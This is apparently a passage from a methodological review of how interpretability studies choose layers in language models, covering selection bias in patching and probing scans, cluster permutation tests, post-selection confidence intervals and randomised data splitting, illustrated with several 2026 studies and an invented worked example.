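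Only the fixed range is chosen without using the scores, so only its average is free of selection bias without further precaution. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) divided a 48-layer Qwen model into fixed thirds and tested it on examples where perturbing the input led to a wrong answer. Patching activations from the unperturbed input into the early third recovered 73.1% of these failed examples, compared with 71.1% for the middle third and 42.3% for the late third. With 84 pairs of inputs, the two-point difference between the early and middle thirds is well within the noise, so the result supports only the claim that patching late layers recovers fewer examples. Patching in random activations as a control unexpectedly recovered 20.5%, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.

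Averaging over a wide range of layers can also hide an effect at one layer. Marín therefore looked at both ranges and single layers when he patched LLaMA-2 13B. The average effect was about zero in every range of depth, and no single layer stood out. He notes that patching several consecutive layers together would help show whether the processing is spread across layers or the single-layer patches missed it.

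Broad labels such as "early" and "late" can be as unstable as layer numbers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) produced 7,561 results by varying the defensible choices in an analysis of one model on one task. The important layers were early in 47.9% of the results, late in 43.6% and middle in 8.5%. Two results picked at random would differ on the band 57% of the time.

A study can also choose where to look by using a rule derived from other models. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) used five models to derive three rules for how deep in a network a LoRA adapter can be placed and still work. It committed the rules nine minutes before saving the first result from four new models. One rule's prediction was within one layer of the measured range in three of the four models. In the fourth, it predicted layer 19, but the measured range was layers 22 to 26.

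Rules that place the band around a peak are safer when a different measurement finds the peak. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) located the layer where a probe showed the strongest effect, then measured the effect of patching at that layer and its two neighbours. Noise in the patching results therefore did not affect the band's position. The study then reported the largest significant patching effect in the band, which reintroduces a small amount of selection. If the three layers had equal true effects and independent errors, the largest estimate would be 0.85 standard errors too high on average.

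*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) selected every layer whose patching score was within 0.05 of the peak. In its four models, the bands were 6, 6, 14 and 9 layers wide, and the widths stayed the same with a tolerance of 0.03 or 0.10. This suggests that the scores fell steeply at the edges of each band. But steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, worked well at early layers where patching had almost no effect, so a band chosen by patching may be the wrong one for steering.

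An absolute threshold can also fail by selecting every layer. In StableLM-2, Marín found roughly full recovery at every layer, including the earliest, and treated this as an artefact. A 30% threshold would have put the whole network in the band.

The exact edges of the band may hardly matter to someone building a tool. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* combined three, five or seven layers in a detector and found differences of at most 0.002. Ranking layers by effect size picked scattered layers and did worse than selecting them by cross-validation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tried to reduce dialect bias by steering. As a control, it compared the four layers that patching had ranked highest with four random layers, the four middle layers and the single top layer. The top four did best, by 2 to 5 points on its bias measure. But the paper weighted those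 four by importance and the random and middle layers equally, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which layers were chosen.

### The longest run among eight layers

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used the last rule in the table on a vision-language model. The study tested whether steering the model with a direction associated with fear made it more likely to call a damaged building unsafe. To choose the layers to steer, Zhou trained probes at each of the model's 28 layers to sort photographs into four emotional categories. Zhou then took the eight layers with the highest validation scores and kept the longest run of consecutive layers among them, requiring at least three. This selected layers 22 to 24.

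Zhou handled the data soundly, training the probes on 844 images, choosing the band on another 280 and keeping a further 280 for the final test. Accuracy on the test images was 71.4% at layer 22 (95% interval 66.0 to 76.7%), compared with 25% for guessing. This was the highest test accuracy of any layer tested, so it may be slightly too high, but the probe clearly did better than guessing.

The evidence for the band's edges is much weaker. Eight layers drawn at random from 28 contain a run of three or more 34% of the time, and the similarity between neighbouring layers makes such runs even more common. If accuracy had risen smoothly to a peak and fallen again, the eight best layers would all have been adjacent, but the longest run had only three layers, so the eight formed at least three separate groups. Most likely, accuracy plateaued in the later layers and noise decided their order. An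 accuracy near 70% on 280 images has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so another 280 images could easily have produced a different band.

Other results in the study also involve layers outside the band. The emotional intensity of a scene was easiest to read at layer 26. Zhou also selected 256 neurons that responded to fear, spread over layers 17 to 27. Only 51 of them were in layers 22 to 24, compared with about 70 if they had been spread evenly. Switching off all 256 cut recognition of fear by 12.9 points and barely changed the other categories, so the neurons that matter for the task aren't confined to the band.

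This does little harm to Zhou's main experiment, because he only needed the band as a place to add the steering vector, and he fixed the choice of layers before moving to the building photographs. It would matter if he had claimed that the model processes fear in layers 22 to 24 but not in layer 21.

### Cluster-based permutation tests

Neuroscientists have a standard test for effects that extend over neighbouring locations. Maris and Oostenveld introduced it in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (2007), and *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* (2026) describes the usual version. Adapted to a patching scan, the steps are:

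1. Calculate a t-statistic at every layer.
2. Mark the layers whose t exceeds a cut-off set in advance, such as 2.
3. Join adjacent marked layers into clusters and add up the t-statistics in each cluster.
4. Flip the sign of each example's effects at random, using the same flip at every layer, then repeat steps 1 to 3 and record the largest cluster total.
5. Repeat step 4 many times, and compare the largest real total with this list.

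A cluster permutation test can detect a moderate effect that covers several layers even when none of them would pass a max-statistic test alone. Four adjacent layers with t-statistics of 2.5 have a cluster total of 10, which may be rare in the shuffled data even if a single t of 2.5 is common. This advantage depends on adjacent locations being related. Layers and token positions have a natural order, but attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so a cluster of heads 5 to 8 has no meaning.

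A significant cluster doesn't show where an effect starts and ends, although researchers often read it that way. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* explains that the null hypothesis is only that the data from two conditions come from the same distribution. Rejecting it shows that the conditions differ, but not that the difference starts at layer 18 and ends at layer 23, because the cluster isn't part of the hypothesis. A higher cut-off in step 2 would usually have given a narrower cluster. The test also doesn't estimate the effect's size, and averaging the effect over the winning cluster would overestimate it.

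Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, kept to these limits. They compared how well language models and vision-language models predict readers' brain activity. They then used a cluster test with 10,000 sign flips to map where on the cortex the difference between the two kinds of model depended on how visual a sentence was, and they called that location descriptive. For the models' layers, they used nested cross-validation instead, so their main comparisons needed no correction for the number of layers.

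### The gap that a threshold creates

Studies that use a threshold often report how much higher the average score is inside the band than outside it. On the data used to choose the band, this difference is always positive, because every layer in the band scored at least the threshold and every other layer scored below it.

Suppose every layer truly recovers 25% of examples, the study has 30 examples, and the band contains every layer that recovers at least 30%. The standard error of one layer's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 30), or 7.9 points, so the threshold is z = 0.63 standard errors above the true rate. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected gap is

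s × φ(z) / [Φ(z) × (1 − Φ(z))],

where s is the standard error, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the chance of a draw below z. The layers in the band will average 34.8% and the others 21.5%, a gap of about 13 points between layers that are all the same. An exact calculation with whole numbers of examples gives the same gap.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the gap is smallest when the threshold equals the true rate, and even then it is 1.6 standard errors, or 12.6 points here. Correlation between layers reduces the gap. With a correlation of 0.9, it would average about 5 points in scans where some layers pass and others don't.

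The band's average is also too high, by 9.8 points. The best of 15 such layers would be about 13.7 points too high, so reporting the band instead of the peak removes less than a third of the bias. Evaluating either one on held-out data removes the bias.

### Six scans of misled arithmetic answers

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, selected a band of layers by applying a threshold to patching results, then checked the band on held-out examples. The study added misleading text to arithmetic problems to make two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, answer incorrectly. The text was of three kinds, labelled few-shot, puzzle and sycophant, giving six combinations of model and text. Tai kept only problems that the model answered correctly without the misleading text and incorrectly with it, then patched in activations from the correct run and counted how often this restored the correct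 number.

The scan covered every second layer plus the last, for a total of 15 layers in Qwen and 17 in Llama. At each layer, Tai patched the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 generated tokens. The test statistic was the spread between the recovery rates at the best and worst layers. To see how large a spread chance would produce, Tai shuffled the layers 5,000 times while preserving how easily each problem recovered overall, then applied a Bonferroni correction for the five patch lengths.

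For the held-out check, Tai randomly split each cell's examples in half 5,000 times. In each split, Tai used one half to define the band as all layers with at least 30% recovery, and the other half to measure the gap between the band and the remaining layers. Tai also recorded how often the two halves had the same best layer. These checks used one-token patches.

| Cell | Examples | Best patch length | Spread, points | p | Corrected p | Held-out gap, points (range over splits) | Same peak in both halves |
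|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, few-shot | 30 | 1 | 57 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 45.1 (30.2 to 60.3) | 0% |
| Qwen, puzzle | 30 | 1 | 57 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 32.6 (19.3 to 43.3) | 33.3% |
| Llama, puzzle | 30 | 1 | 40 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 17.7 (4.0 to 34.6) | 49.3% |
| Qwen, few-shot | 19 | 4 | 42 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 5.5 (−9.2 to 20.0) | 51.7% |
| Qwen, sycophant | 30 | 16 | 37 | 0.020 | 0.101 | −6.4 (−15.2 to −0.5) | 0% |
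| Llama, sycophant | 30 | 16 | 23 | 0.097 | 0.485 | No band | 7.9% |

Two cells look significant at their best patch length, but not after correction for the other four lengths. Tai calls these cells exploratory. The three confirmed cells would remain significant even after correction for all 30 comparisons (five patch lengths in each of six cells), because their p-values are below 0.001 and multiplying them by 30 keeps them below 0.03.

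The shuffling test assumes that the layers are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. Layers can violate this assumption even when no band is special, because neighbouring layers tend to recover the same problems and shuffling destroys that similarity. The sign flips that Robbani applied to all 32 layers together preserve the similarity, but they test whether any layer has an effect, not whether the layers differ.

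The layers also differ in what a patch can do. A one-token patch at the last layer can affect the rest of the answer only by changing the next token, because no later layer reads that layer's output. A patch in the middle of the network can also affect how later tokens read that position. It would therefore be surprising if all layers had the same recovery rate, and with p-values this small they probably don't. But a significant spread shows only that the best and worst layers differ, and doesn't test the edges of the band.

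Once a researcher has frozen a band, they can use a simpler test that doesn't treat all the layers as interchangeable. For each new example, they subtract the average recovery outside the band from the average inside it, then randomly flip the signs of these differences. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared pairs of layers in this way. Reversing the sign of one participant's difference is equivalent to swapping the two layers' labels for that participant, and it keeps each participant's measurements together.

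### Are bands stable and peaks not?

Tai concludes that the band is the stable quantity, because the held-out gaps stay positive in the confirmed cells while the two halves agree on the best layer at most 49.3% of the time. The gaps are good evidence that some layers work better than others, but comparing them with peak agreement is unfair because the two columns measure different things. The gap measures how well the layers chosen on one half score on the other, so a band can pass even if its edges move in every split. Peak agreement requires both halves to pick exactly the same layer out of 15 or 17. A fair comparison would measure either how much the bands from the two halves overlap or how well the best layer from one half scores on the other. Tai reports how often a band formed, but neither of these measures.

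Half of 30 examples is also very little data for identifying a peak. Suppose there are only two candidate layers, with true recovery rates of 60% and 50%. The peak will fall at the same layer in two independent halves about 59% of the time with 15 examples in each half, and about 86% of the time with 100. Low agreement between halves of 15 therefore doesn't show that the peak would keep moving in a larger study.

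Ties between layers lower the agreement between halves further. Suppose two layers each recover 20 of the 30 examples. If the first recovers 11 in one half and the second recovers 9, then the first recovers 9 in the other half and the second recovers 11. The layer that recovers more in one half always recovers fewer in the other, so the halves can agree only if the layers tie in both. When several layers tie for the top score, agreement becomes very rare.

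This probably explains the strangest figures in the table. If all the layers were equally good and the halves were independent samples, the halves would pick the same layer 6 or 7% of the time by chance. Agreement in the cell with the largest held-out gap is 0%, which is below chance. Ties within one sample can push agreement that low, but instability in new data can't. The highest agreement, 51.7%, is in a cell that failed the permutation test, so agreement on the peak layer is a poor guide to whether there is an effect.

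The held-out gap has a similar quirk. The two halves make up the same 30 examples, so for any band, the gaps in the two halves always add up to twice the gap in the full sample. If all the layers have equal recovery rates in the full sample, a gap of 14 points in the selecting half must come with a gap of −14 points in the other. For instance, if every layer recovers exactly 8 of the 30 examples, but different ones, the held-out gap will average about −14 points. This probably explains the negative gap in Qwen's sycophant cell, where the best and worst layers differed by only 13 points, or four examples. A reader might otherwise think that the band's layers were worse than the rest.

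For the same reason, 5,000 splits aren't 5,000 replications, as Tai acknowledges. If layer 26 did well on these 30 problems by luck, it will tend to do well in both halves of most splits, so the ranges in the table aren't confidence intervals for new problems.

A separate run gives some idea of how far the peak can move. The main scans stored the models' weights in four bits each to save memory, and Tai repeated the Qwen puzzle scan with 16-bit weights:

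| Layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 13% | 23% | 13% | 27% | 33% | 47% | 40% | 23% | 30% | 40% |

The peak moved from layer 26 to layer 20, and recovery at layer 26 fell by half, to 30%. At the original threshold of 30%, the band would now be layers 18 to 22 and 26 to 27, with a gap at layer 24. Tai reads this as the same middle-to-late band with a different peak, which is reasonable as a broad description, but the band's edges changed too. The claim that still holds is that layers in the second half of the network tend to work better.

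### Running the frozen location again

Tai also took the best layer from each of the two puzzle cells, which was layer 26 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. Tai then fixed each layer and the patch length and tested them on larger sets. These tests cover single layers, not bands, so they show whether the best layer's score replicates, even if that layer would no longer rank first.

| Test at the frozen layer | Qwen, puzzle | Llama, puzzle |
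|---|---|---|
| Original scan, 30 examples | 60% (42 to 76%) | 40% (25 to 58%) |
| Frozen rerun, 100 examples | 47% (37.5 to 56.7%) | 39% (30.0 to 48.8%) |
| Later audit, 100 examples | 40% (31 to 50%) | 45% (36 to 55%) |

(All are 95% intervals by the same method, calculated here for the Llama scan and for both audits.)

Qwen's rate fell 13 points in the rerun. Selection bias could produce a fall of about that size, since with 30 examples the best of 15 equally good layers would score about 15 points too high. The fall is also only 1.3 standard errors, so sampling noise could explain it. Llama's rate hardly changed. In both cells, recovery in the larger sets was far above zero, but that is easy to achieve. Tai included only problems that the model got wrong under the misleading text, so recovery without a patch is zero by construction, and any disturbance that changes the answer can only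 raise it.

These tests add more to the original scan if they used new problems. Tai states that the scan's 30 problems and the audit's 100 didn't overlap for the two puzzle cells, but doesn't state this for the few-shot cells or the frozen rerun. If the rerun's 100 problems included the original 30, the other 70 would have had recovery rates of 41% in Qwen and 39% in Llama. The audit figures are therefore the safest to quote.

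The protocol also says that audits reuse an earlier set of problems where it still qualifies, so it's hard to tell how many problems the audit and the rerun share. The two sets can't be identical, at least in these two cells. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same problems with the same patch should have given the same recovery rate both times.

Tai also tested Qwen's frozen layer on MATH-500, a different set of mathematics problems that had not been used to choose the layer. It recovered 13 of 50 answers, or 26% (15.9 to 39.6%). A later audit on MATH-500 reused 40 of the 50 problems, so its result of 28% adds little independent evidence.

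### Random activations at the same location

If patching in activations from the correct run restores the correct answer, that suggests the patched layer carried the answer. Tai tested this by instead patching the same location with random numbers that had the same standard deviation as the real activations, all zeros, or activations from a different layer of the correct run.

| Cell | Examples | Correct activations | Random | Zeros | From another layer | Correct minus random, points (95% interval) |
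|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, puzzle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% | −2 (−15 to 11) |
| Llama, puzzle | 100 | 45% | 42.3% | 31% | 50% | 2.7 (−6.7 to 12.0) |
| Llama, few-shot | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% | 18 (8 to 28) |
| Qwen, few-shot | 22 | 45.5% | 36.4–50.0% | 40.9% | 13.6% | 3.0 (−18.2 to 27.3) |

In both puzzle cells, random numbers restored the right answer about as often as the correct activations did. But the intervals include an advantage of 11 or 12 points for the correct activations, which would be a sizeable share of a 40 to 45% recovery rate. Tai's label for these cells requires only that the advantage be below 25 points, which is a generous margin, and the full procedure accepts up to a 20% chance of a wrong label. The Qwen few-shot cell has 22 examples, too few to show whether the correct activations do better than random numbers.

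In the Llama few-shot cell, by contrast, correct activations had an 18-point advantage over random numbers, so some of the recovery does seem to depend on what the activations contain. Even so, random numbers recovered 52% of the answers, about three quarters as many as the correct activations. Tai used only one random seed in this cell and describes the result as a candidate that needs repeating.

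Other checks in the Qwen puzzle cell also suggest that the patch works largely by disturbing the misled answer. Activations from a different problem recovered 43% of the original 30 examples, compared with 60% for activations from the matching problem. In a set of 31 problems, using the same fixed activation for every problem recovered 55%, compared with 61% for matching activations. Having the model paraphrase the prompt recovered 50%. In the 16-bit run, patching the last layer recovered 40% of answers, though a patch there can directly change only one generated token. Changing the first word may be enough to start the model on a new calculation, and a random vector could make that change.

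The choice of layer still mattered. In the original Qwen scan, patching correct activations into layer 14 recovered only 13% of answers, far fewer than were later recovered by patching random numbers into layer 26. Layer 26 is therefore an effective place to interrupt the misled answer, at least with four-bit weights, but the patching results are not good evidence that layer 26 held the correct answer.

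## Estimating the effect at a chosen layer when the data cannot be split

Some studies have too few independent examples to split. Robbani's patching test had 12 pairs of groups, so halving the data would have left six pairs for choosing a layer and six for scoring it. Readers of a published scan often have only one score and one standard error per layer. Neufeld and colleagues point out that splitting is impossible in that situation, because a single number can't go on both sides of the split.

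A corrected p-value can still show that an effect exists somewhere, but it doesn't give the size of the effect at the winning layer. An ordinary confidence interval for that effect is unreliable because it is centred too high. With 32 equally good layers and independent errors, a 95% interval at the winning layer contains the true score only about 44% of the time.

Some studies acknowledge the problem without correcting for it. *PRISM* gives a 95% interval for each layer's probe and warns that these intervals don't account for picking the best layer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correct answers in the activations of diffusion language models, reports the highest AUC across layers and states that it used the same scores to choose the layer.

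### Intervals wide enough for every layer

Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, in 95% of studies, all 32 contain their layers' true scores. The chosen layer's interval is one of the 32, so it contains the true score at least as often, however the researcher chose the layer. A Bonferroni correction gives each interval a 0.05/32 chance of missing the true score, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.16. In the invented scan, where layer 20 restored 31% of the answers with a standard error of 3.3 points, the interval widens from 25–37% to 21–41%.

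A researcher who reports only the top layer can use a slightly smaller multiplier. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, cite a result by Benjamini and others that lowers it to 2.96 for 32 independent layers. Correlation between layers also lowers the multiplier, to about 2.5 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. To find the multiplier in real data, the researcher resamples the examples many times, using the same resample at every layer, and records the largest standardised deviation each time, much as in a max-statistic test.

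The Bonferroni version has the advantage of covering the whole curve. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of model leaderboards, notes that scores near the top of a ranking tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. The gap between the best and worst layers is therefore exaggerated at both ends, and simultaneous intervals allow for both errors.

But the Bonferroni interval is still centred on the inflated score, and its guarantee holds only on average across good and bad selections. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulation with a single real effect, the 90% interval contained the winner's true effect in 98% of datasets overall, but in only 81% of those where the wrong candidate won. A researcher who picks the wrong layer is thus also more likely to report an interval that misses that layer's true effect.

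### Allowing for the fact that the layer won

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, propose the stricter standard that the error rate should hold among the tests researchers choose to run. Suppose researchers measure many quantities whose true values are zero, but test only those that come out more than one standard error from zero. An ordinary 5% test will then give a false positive 16% of the time. Raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings the rate back to 5%.

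The same reasoning works for the best of several layers. Let z be the winner's score and r the runner-up's, both measured in standard errors above the value expected with no effect. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the winner could have won only by scoring above r. Its score therefore follows the part of the normal curve above r, and the one-sided p-value is the normal tail beyond z divided by the tail beyond r:

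p = [1 − Φ(z)] / [1 − Φ(r)].

The same truncated curve gives a corrected estimate and a 95% confidence interval. The estimate is the true effect that would give a winning score a 50% chance of being z or more. The interval's limits are the effects that would make that chance 2.5% and 97.5%.

| Winner | Runner-up | One-sided p | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0007 / 0.067 ≈ 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.6 to 5.2 |
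| 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.0007 / 0.0013 ≈ 0.51 | −0.1 | −15.3 to 4.7 |

The correction barely changes the estimate when the chosen layer scores well above the runner-up. If the runner-up scores 3.0, however, the same score of 3.2 provides no evidence of an effect at the chosen layer, because a layer with no effect that happened to score above 3.0 would usually score only slightly above it. The lower limit of −15.3 is too low to be useful.

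This looks paradoxical because two layers scoring above 3 are better evidence than one that an effect exists somewhere. The one-sided Bonferroni p-value for the winner is 0.022 in both rows. But Fithian and colleagues explain that conditioning on the selection discards whatever the selection itself revealed. Here that includes the surprising fact of a score above 3.0, so the test doesn't use it as evidence.

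Near-ties are common in layer scans. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed ten layers in each of three models for three concepts. From three eighths of the network's depth onwards, a model's AUC for a concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers, and the best layer beat the one the study had used by at most 0.006. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a broad plateau peaking at layer 23 in both of its models. The smaller model's peak AUC was 0.726, with a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.745 that overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that conditional intervals of this kind have infinite expected width, so the −15.3 is not an anomaly.

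### What correlation changes

The formula above assumes independent errors, which layers scored on the same examples rarely have. If the winner and a rival have equal standard errors and their errors have correlation ρ, the cut-off is no longer the rival's score. It becomes z − (z − r)/(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 has the same effect as making the lead ten times larger. Most of the winner's error is then shared with the rival, and beating the rival says little about that shared part. For scores of 3.2 and 3.0:

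| Correlation | Cut-off | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.049 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.006 |

The researcher has to calculate the cut-off for every other layer and use the highest. It may not be the runner-up's, because a layer that scored slightly lower can have a higher cut-off if its errors are less correlated with the winner's.

Many near-ties therefore need little correction when errors are highly correlated across layers, but the result is very sensitive to the exact correlation. In the invented scan, layer 20 led layer 19 by 1.5 points. With independent errors, the corrected estimate is 27% and the interval runs from 4 to 37%. With a correlation of 0.9 between all layers, the estimate is 31% and the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. Two hundred text pairs are enough to estimate a correlation that high quite well. With 12 pairs,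 an estimate of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.97, which would multiply the lead by between 3 and 36.

### Choosing the layer with added noise

Zrnic and Jordan reduce the correction by making the choice depend less on the data. They call a selection rule η-stable if someone who knew the rule and the distribution of the data, but hadn't seen the data, could closely imitate its choices. Specifically, with high probability, each choice must be at most e^η times as likely under the rule as under the imitation, and vice versa. An ordinary interval is then valid for the selected layer if the researcher divides its permitted error rate by e^η. When η is zero, the choice can't depend on the data and no correction is needed.

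To make the selection stable, the researcher adds random noise to every layer's score, picks the layer with the highest noisy score, and centres the interval on that layer's original score. With η = 1 and the study's illustrative setting for the method's other parameter, the interval extends 2.60 standard errors on each side, regardless of the number of candidates. For 1,024 independent attention heads, a Bonferroni correction would require 4.06 standard errors.

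The added noise makes the choice of layer worse. For 32 layers, these settings require noise that moves each score by 6.7 standard errors on average, or 22 points in the invented scan. Layer 32, which restored only 4.5% of the answers, would then beat layer 20 about a quarter of the time. Just to match the interval width that the 2.96 multiplier gives, the noise must still average about three standard errors. The method is therefore a poor fit for an ordinary layer scan. It suits searches over many candidates where one leads by a huge margin, or data with dependencies over time or space that rule out splitting.

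Researchers can add much less noise if they also condition on the selection. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of half a standard error, the chosen layer's original score is 3.2, and the highest noisy score among the others is 3.0. With independent errors, the p-value falls from 0.51 without noise to 0.15 with it, because a layer can now be chosen with an original score somewhat below 3.0. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues with regression trees, which divide data into groups, combining noise with conditioning gave shorter intervals than splitting the data for the same quality of selection, and none of them were extremely long. However, researchers have to derive a new conditional distribution for every selection rule.

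### Splitting each score instead of the examples

Another use of noise is to turn each score into two independent ones. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, start with a score Y that has a known standard error s and draw normal noise W with variance γs². They then calculate

U = Y + W and V = Y − W/γ.

U and V have the same expected value as Y. They are also independent, because the noise enters them with opposite signs and exactly cancels the covariance created by the error they share. The researcher chooses the layer with the highest U and estimates its effect from V, using an ordinary confidence interval. The method works for any selection rule, including choosing by eye, as long as the researcher looks only at U when choosing.

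With γ = 1, each version contains half the information. If the noise drawn for layer 20 is −2 points, its selection score is 29% and its evaluation score is 33%. Both scores have a standard error of 4.6 points, so the interval is 33% ± 9.1 points. The Bonferroni interval is wider, at ±10.3 points, and is still centred too high.

Splitting the 200 text pairs in half would also give a standard error of 4.6 points. Rasines and Young's method has an advantage over plain splitting when examples carry unequal amounts of information, for instance when a few source texts supply most of it. If a random split is equally likely to leave 30% or 70% of the information for evaluation, its intervals will be 7% longer on average than if it left exactly half. Rasines and Young prove that their method gives shorter intervals on average in normal linear models with unequal examples, though a particular split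 may still do better. Their method also uses every example for both the choice and the estimate, so a rare kind of example can't end up entirely on one side.

The method needs roughly normal scores and a known standard error. If the assumed standard error is too small, the noise doesn't fully cancel the shared error and some selection bias remains. For a layer scan, the noise also needs the same correlations between layers as the errors, because independent noise at each layer would leave the selection scores correlated with the evaluation scores of neighbouring layers. A single success or failure can't be split this way, so a patching study has to add the noise to the layers' average recovery rates.

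Neufeld and colleagues show what happens when the assumptions fail. They divided 1,000 cells of one type into two artificial clusters and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters. A variant of the method that assumes Poisson-distributed counts gave p-values that were closer to correct than those from reusing the same data, but still too small. They suspect that the counts weren't Poisson, which would have left the two versions of the data dependent.

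A researcher who can split at least part of the data can also use what Fithian and colleagues call data carving. The researcher chooses the layer on one part, then estimates the effect from all the data, conditional on that choice. Fithian and colleagues prove that under general conditions data carving is more powerful than plain splitting, but Neufeld and colleagues note that software for it isn't readily available.

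### Which method to use

A search of preprints found no study that uses conditional inference, noisy selection or randomised splitting to correct for the choice of a layer or head in a language model. The closest was *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024), which calculates p-values for the image regions that a network's attention selects, conditional on that selection. Without such studies, researchers have to choose a method based on how well a scan meets its assumptions.

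The researcher should choose the method before seeing the scores. Switching to the conditional interval because the top-scoring layer has a large lead is another selection, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Simultaneous intervals are the safest default. They are the right choice when the selection rule was informal, when there are only about a dozen independent clusters, or when a reader has only a published table. With few clusters, the multiplier should come from a t-distribution, which raises it to about 4.2 for 12 clusters and 32 layers.

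Randomised splitting with γ = 1 is better if the main goal is an unbiased estimate and there are enough examples to estimate the standard errors and correlations well. Its multiplier is 2.77 for any number of candidates, which is smaller than the Bonferroni multiplier for 32 layers and much smaller than the one for 1,024 heads. A simultaneous interval can be narrower when layers are highly correlated, but its centre is still too high.

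Conditional inference without added noise makes sense only if earlier work gives good reason to expect one layer to clearly lead the others. When its lead over every other layer, divided by 1 − ρ, exceeds about three standard errors, the conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary one.

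## Checking a published claim about a layer

Readers of a published layer scan rarely have its results for individual examples, but they can usually check the claim using the abstract, methods section and appendix. The steps below work best in order, because the wording of the claim determines what readers have to rule out in the later steps.

1. Identify the claim. Find the strongest sentence the paper makes about the layer, and decide whether it concerns the existence of an effect, its size, a difference between layers, or the edges of a band.
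2. Reconstruct the search. Multiply the number of layers by the number of token positions, patch lengths, prompts and metrics that the researchers tried. The appendix often lists settings that the main text leaves out.
3. Find out which data chose the location. It may have been a separate selection set, an earlier experiment, or the same test scores that the paper reports.
4. Identify the independent units, such as source texts, people or templates, and check that the error bars are based on them.
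5. Look for a frozen retest, in which the researchers fixed the location and every other setting, then scored it on new data.
6. Ask what else could produce the effect.

When a study chooses a layer using the same scores it reports, it matters whether the bias favours the conclusion. *Knowing When Not to Answer* trained probes to detect requests that leave out necessary details, and tested them on subject areas that the training data didn't cover. It picked the best layer for each new area using the scores from that area, and calls the results optimistic upper bounds. It concludes that the probes transfer poorly to some areas. Picking the best layer can only make transfer look better, so selection bias can't explain the poor results. It could still inflate the good ones, so a reader shouldn't quote the highest of them as evidence that probes transfer well. Another of the paper's results hardly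 depends on the layer, because in all four models the AUC was between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer).

Which unit to treat as independent depends on what the claim generalises to. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, resampled whole proteins for some of its confidence intervals because the amino acids within one protein aren't independent. For an estimate that pooled 21 layers, it resampled whole layers.

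A reader can also pick the wrong layer from a plot of average effects. When Robbani patched each layer for groups defined by race and religion, layer 7 moved the model's answers three times as far on average as layer 1 did (0.0030 against 0.0010). But only layer 1, whose effect was steadier, passed the corrected test by item, and no layer passed the test by pair.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran an unusually thorough frozen retest. They studied an early stage of training when language models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with John instead of Mary. On one set of prompts, they replaced each attention head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement helped. In a model with 144 heads, 21 passed. They ranked these on a second set of prompts and froze the selection. Then they split the remaining names and sentence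 templates into two non-overlapping groups, one to calculate the replacement outputs and the other to measure the effect.

Replacing the frozen heads' outputs raised the preference for the right name by 0.804 logits in this model and by 0.180 to 0.381 in three others. All four confidence intervals, which account for prompts that share a template, were above zero. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain relative to a third, unrelated name, the interval was above zero in only two of the four models.

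The last step is still necessary after a successful retest. In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second "John" with those from a matching prompt that had a different name there, and the preference for Mary rose by 0.953 logits. Replacing them with random numbers raised it by 0.920. They concluded that the benefit came from disrupting the original activations. Disruption probably also explains the benefit in Tai's puzzle cells. An effect can also be real without being specific to the task, as Huang found for the five copying heads in GPT-2 Small.

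### An invented case: 18 of 30 answers

Suppose a paper reports that a model stores the correct answers to arithmetic problems at layer 20, even when misleading text makes it answer wrongly. The evidence is that patching layer 20 restored 18 of 30 answers, or 60%. The researchers tried 32 layers and five patch lengths on the same 30 problems and reported the best combination. From earlier work, they know that 30% of such answers come right anyway if they reword the problem slightly. (All of this is invented.)

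If the true rate is 30%, the chance of restoring at least 18 of 30 answers is about 0.0006. That would be the p-value if the researchers had fixed the layer and patch length in advance. The corrected value depends on how much of the search the reader counts:

| What the reader counts | Tests | Bonferroni-corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| The reported combination only | 1 | 0.0006 |
| All layers at one patch length | 32 | 0.02 |
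| All layers at all patch lengths | 160 | 0.10 |

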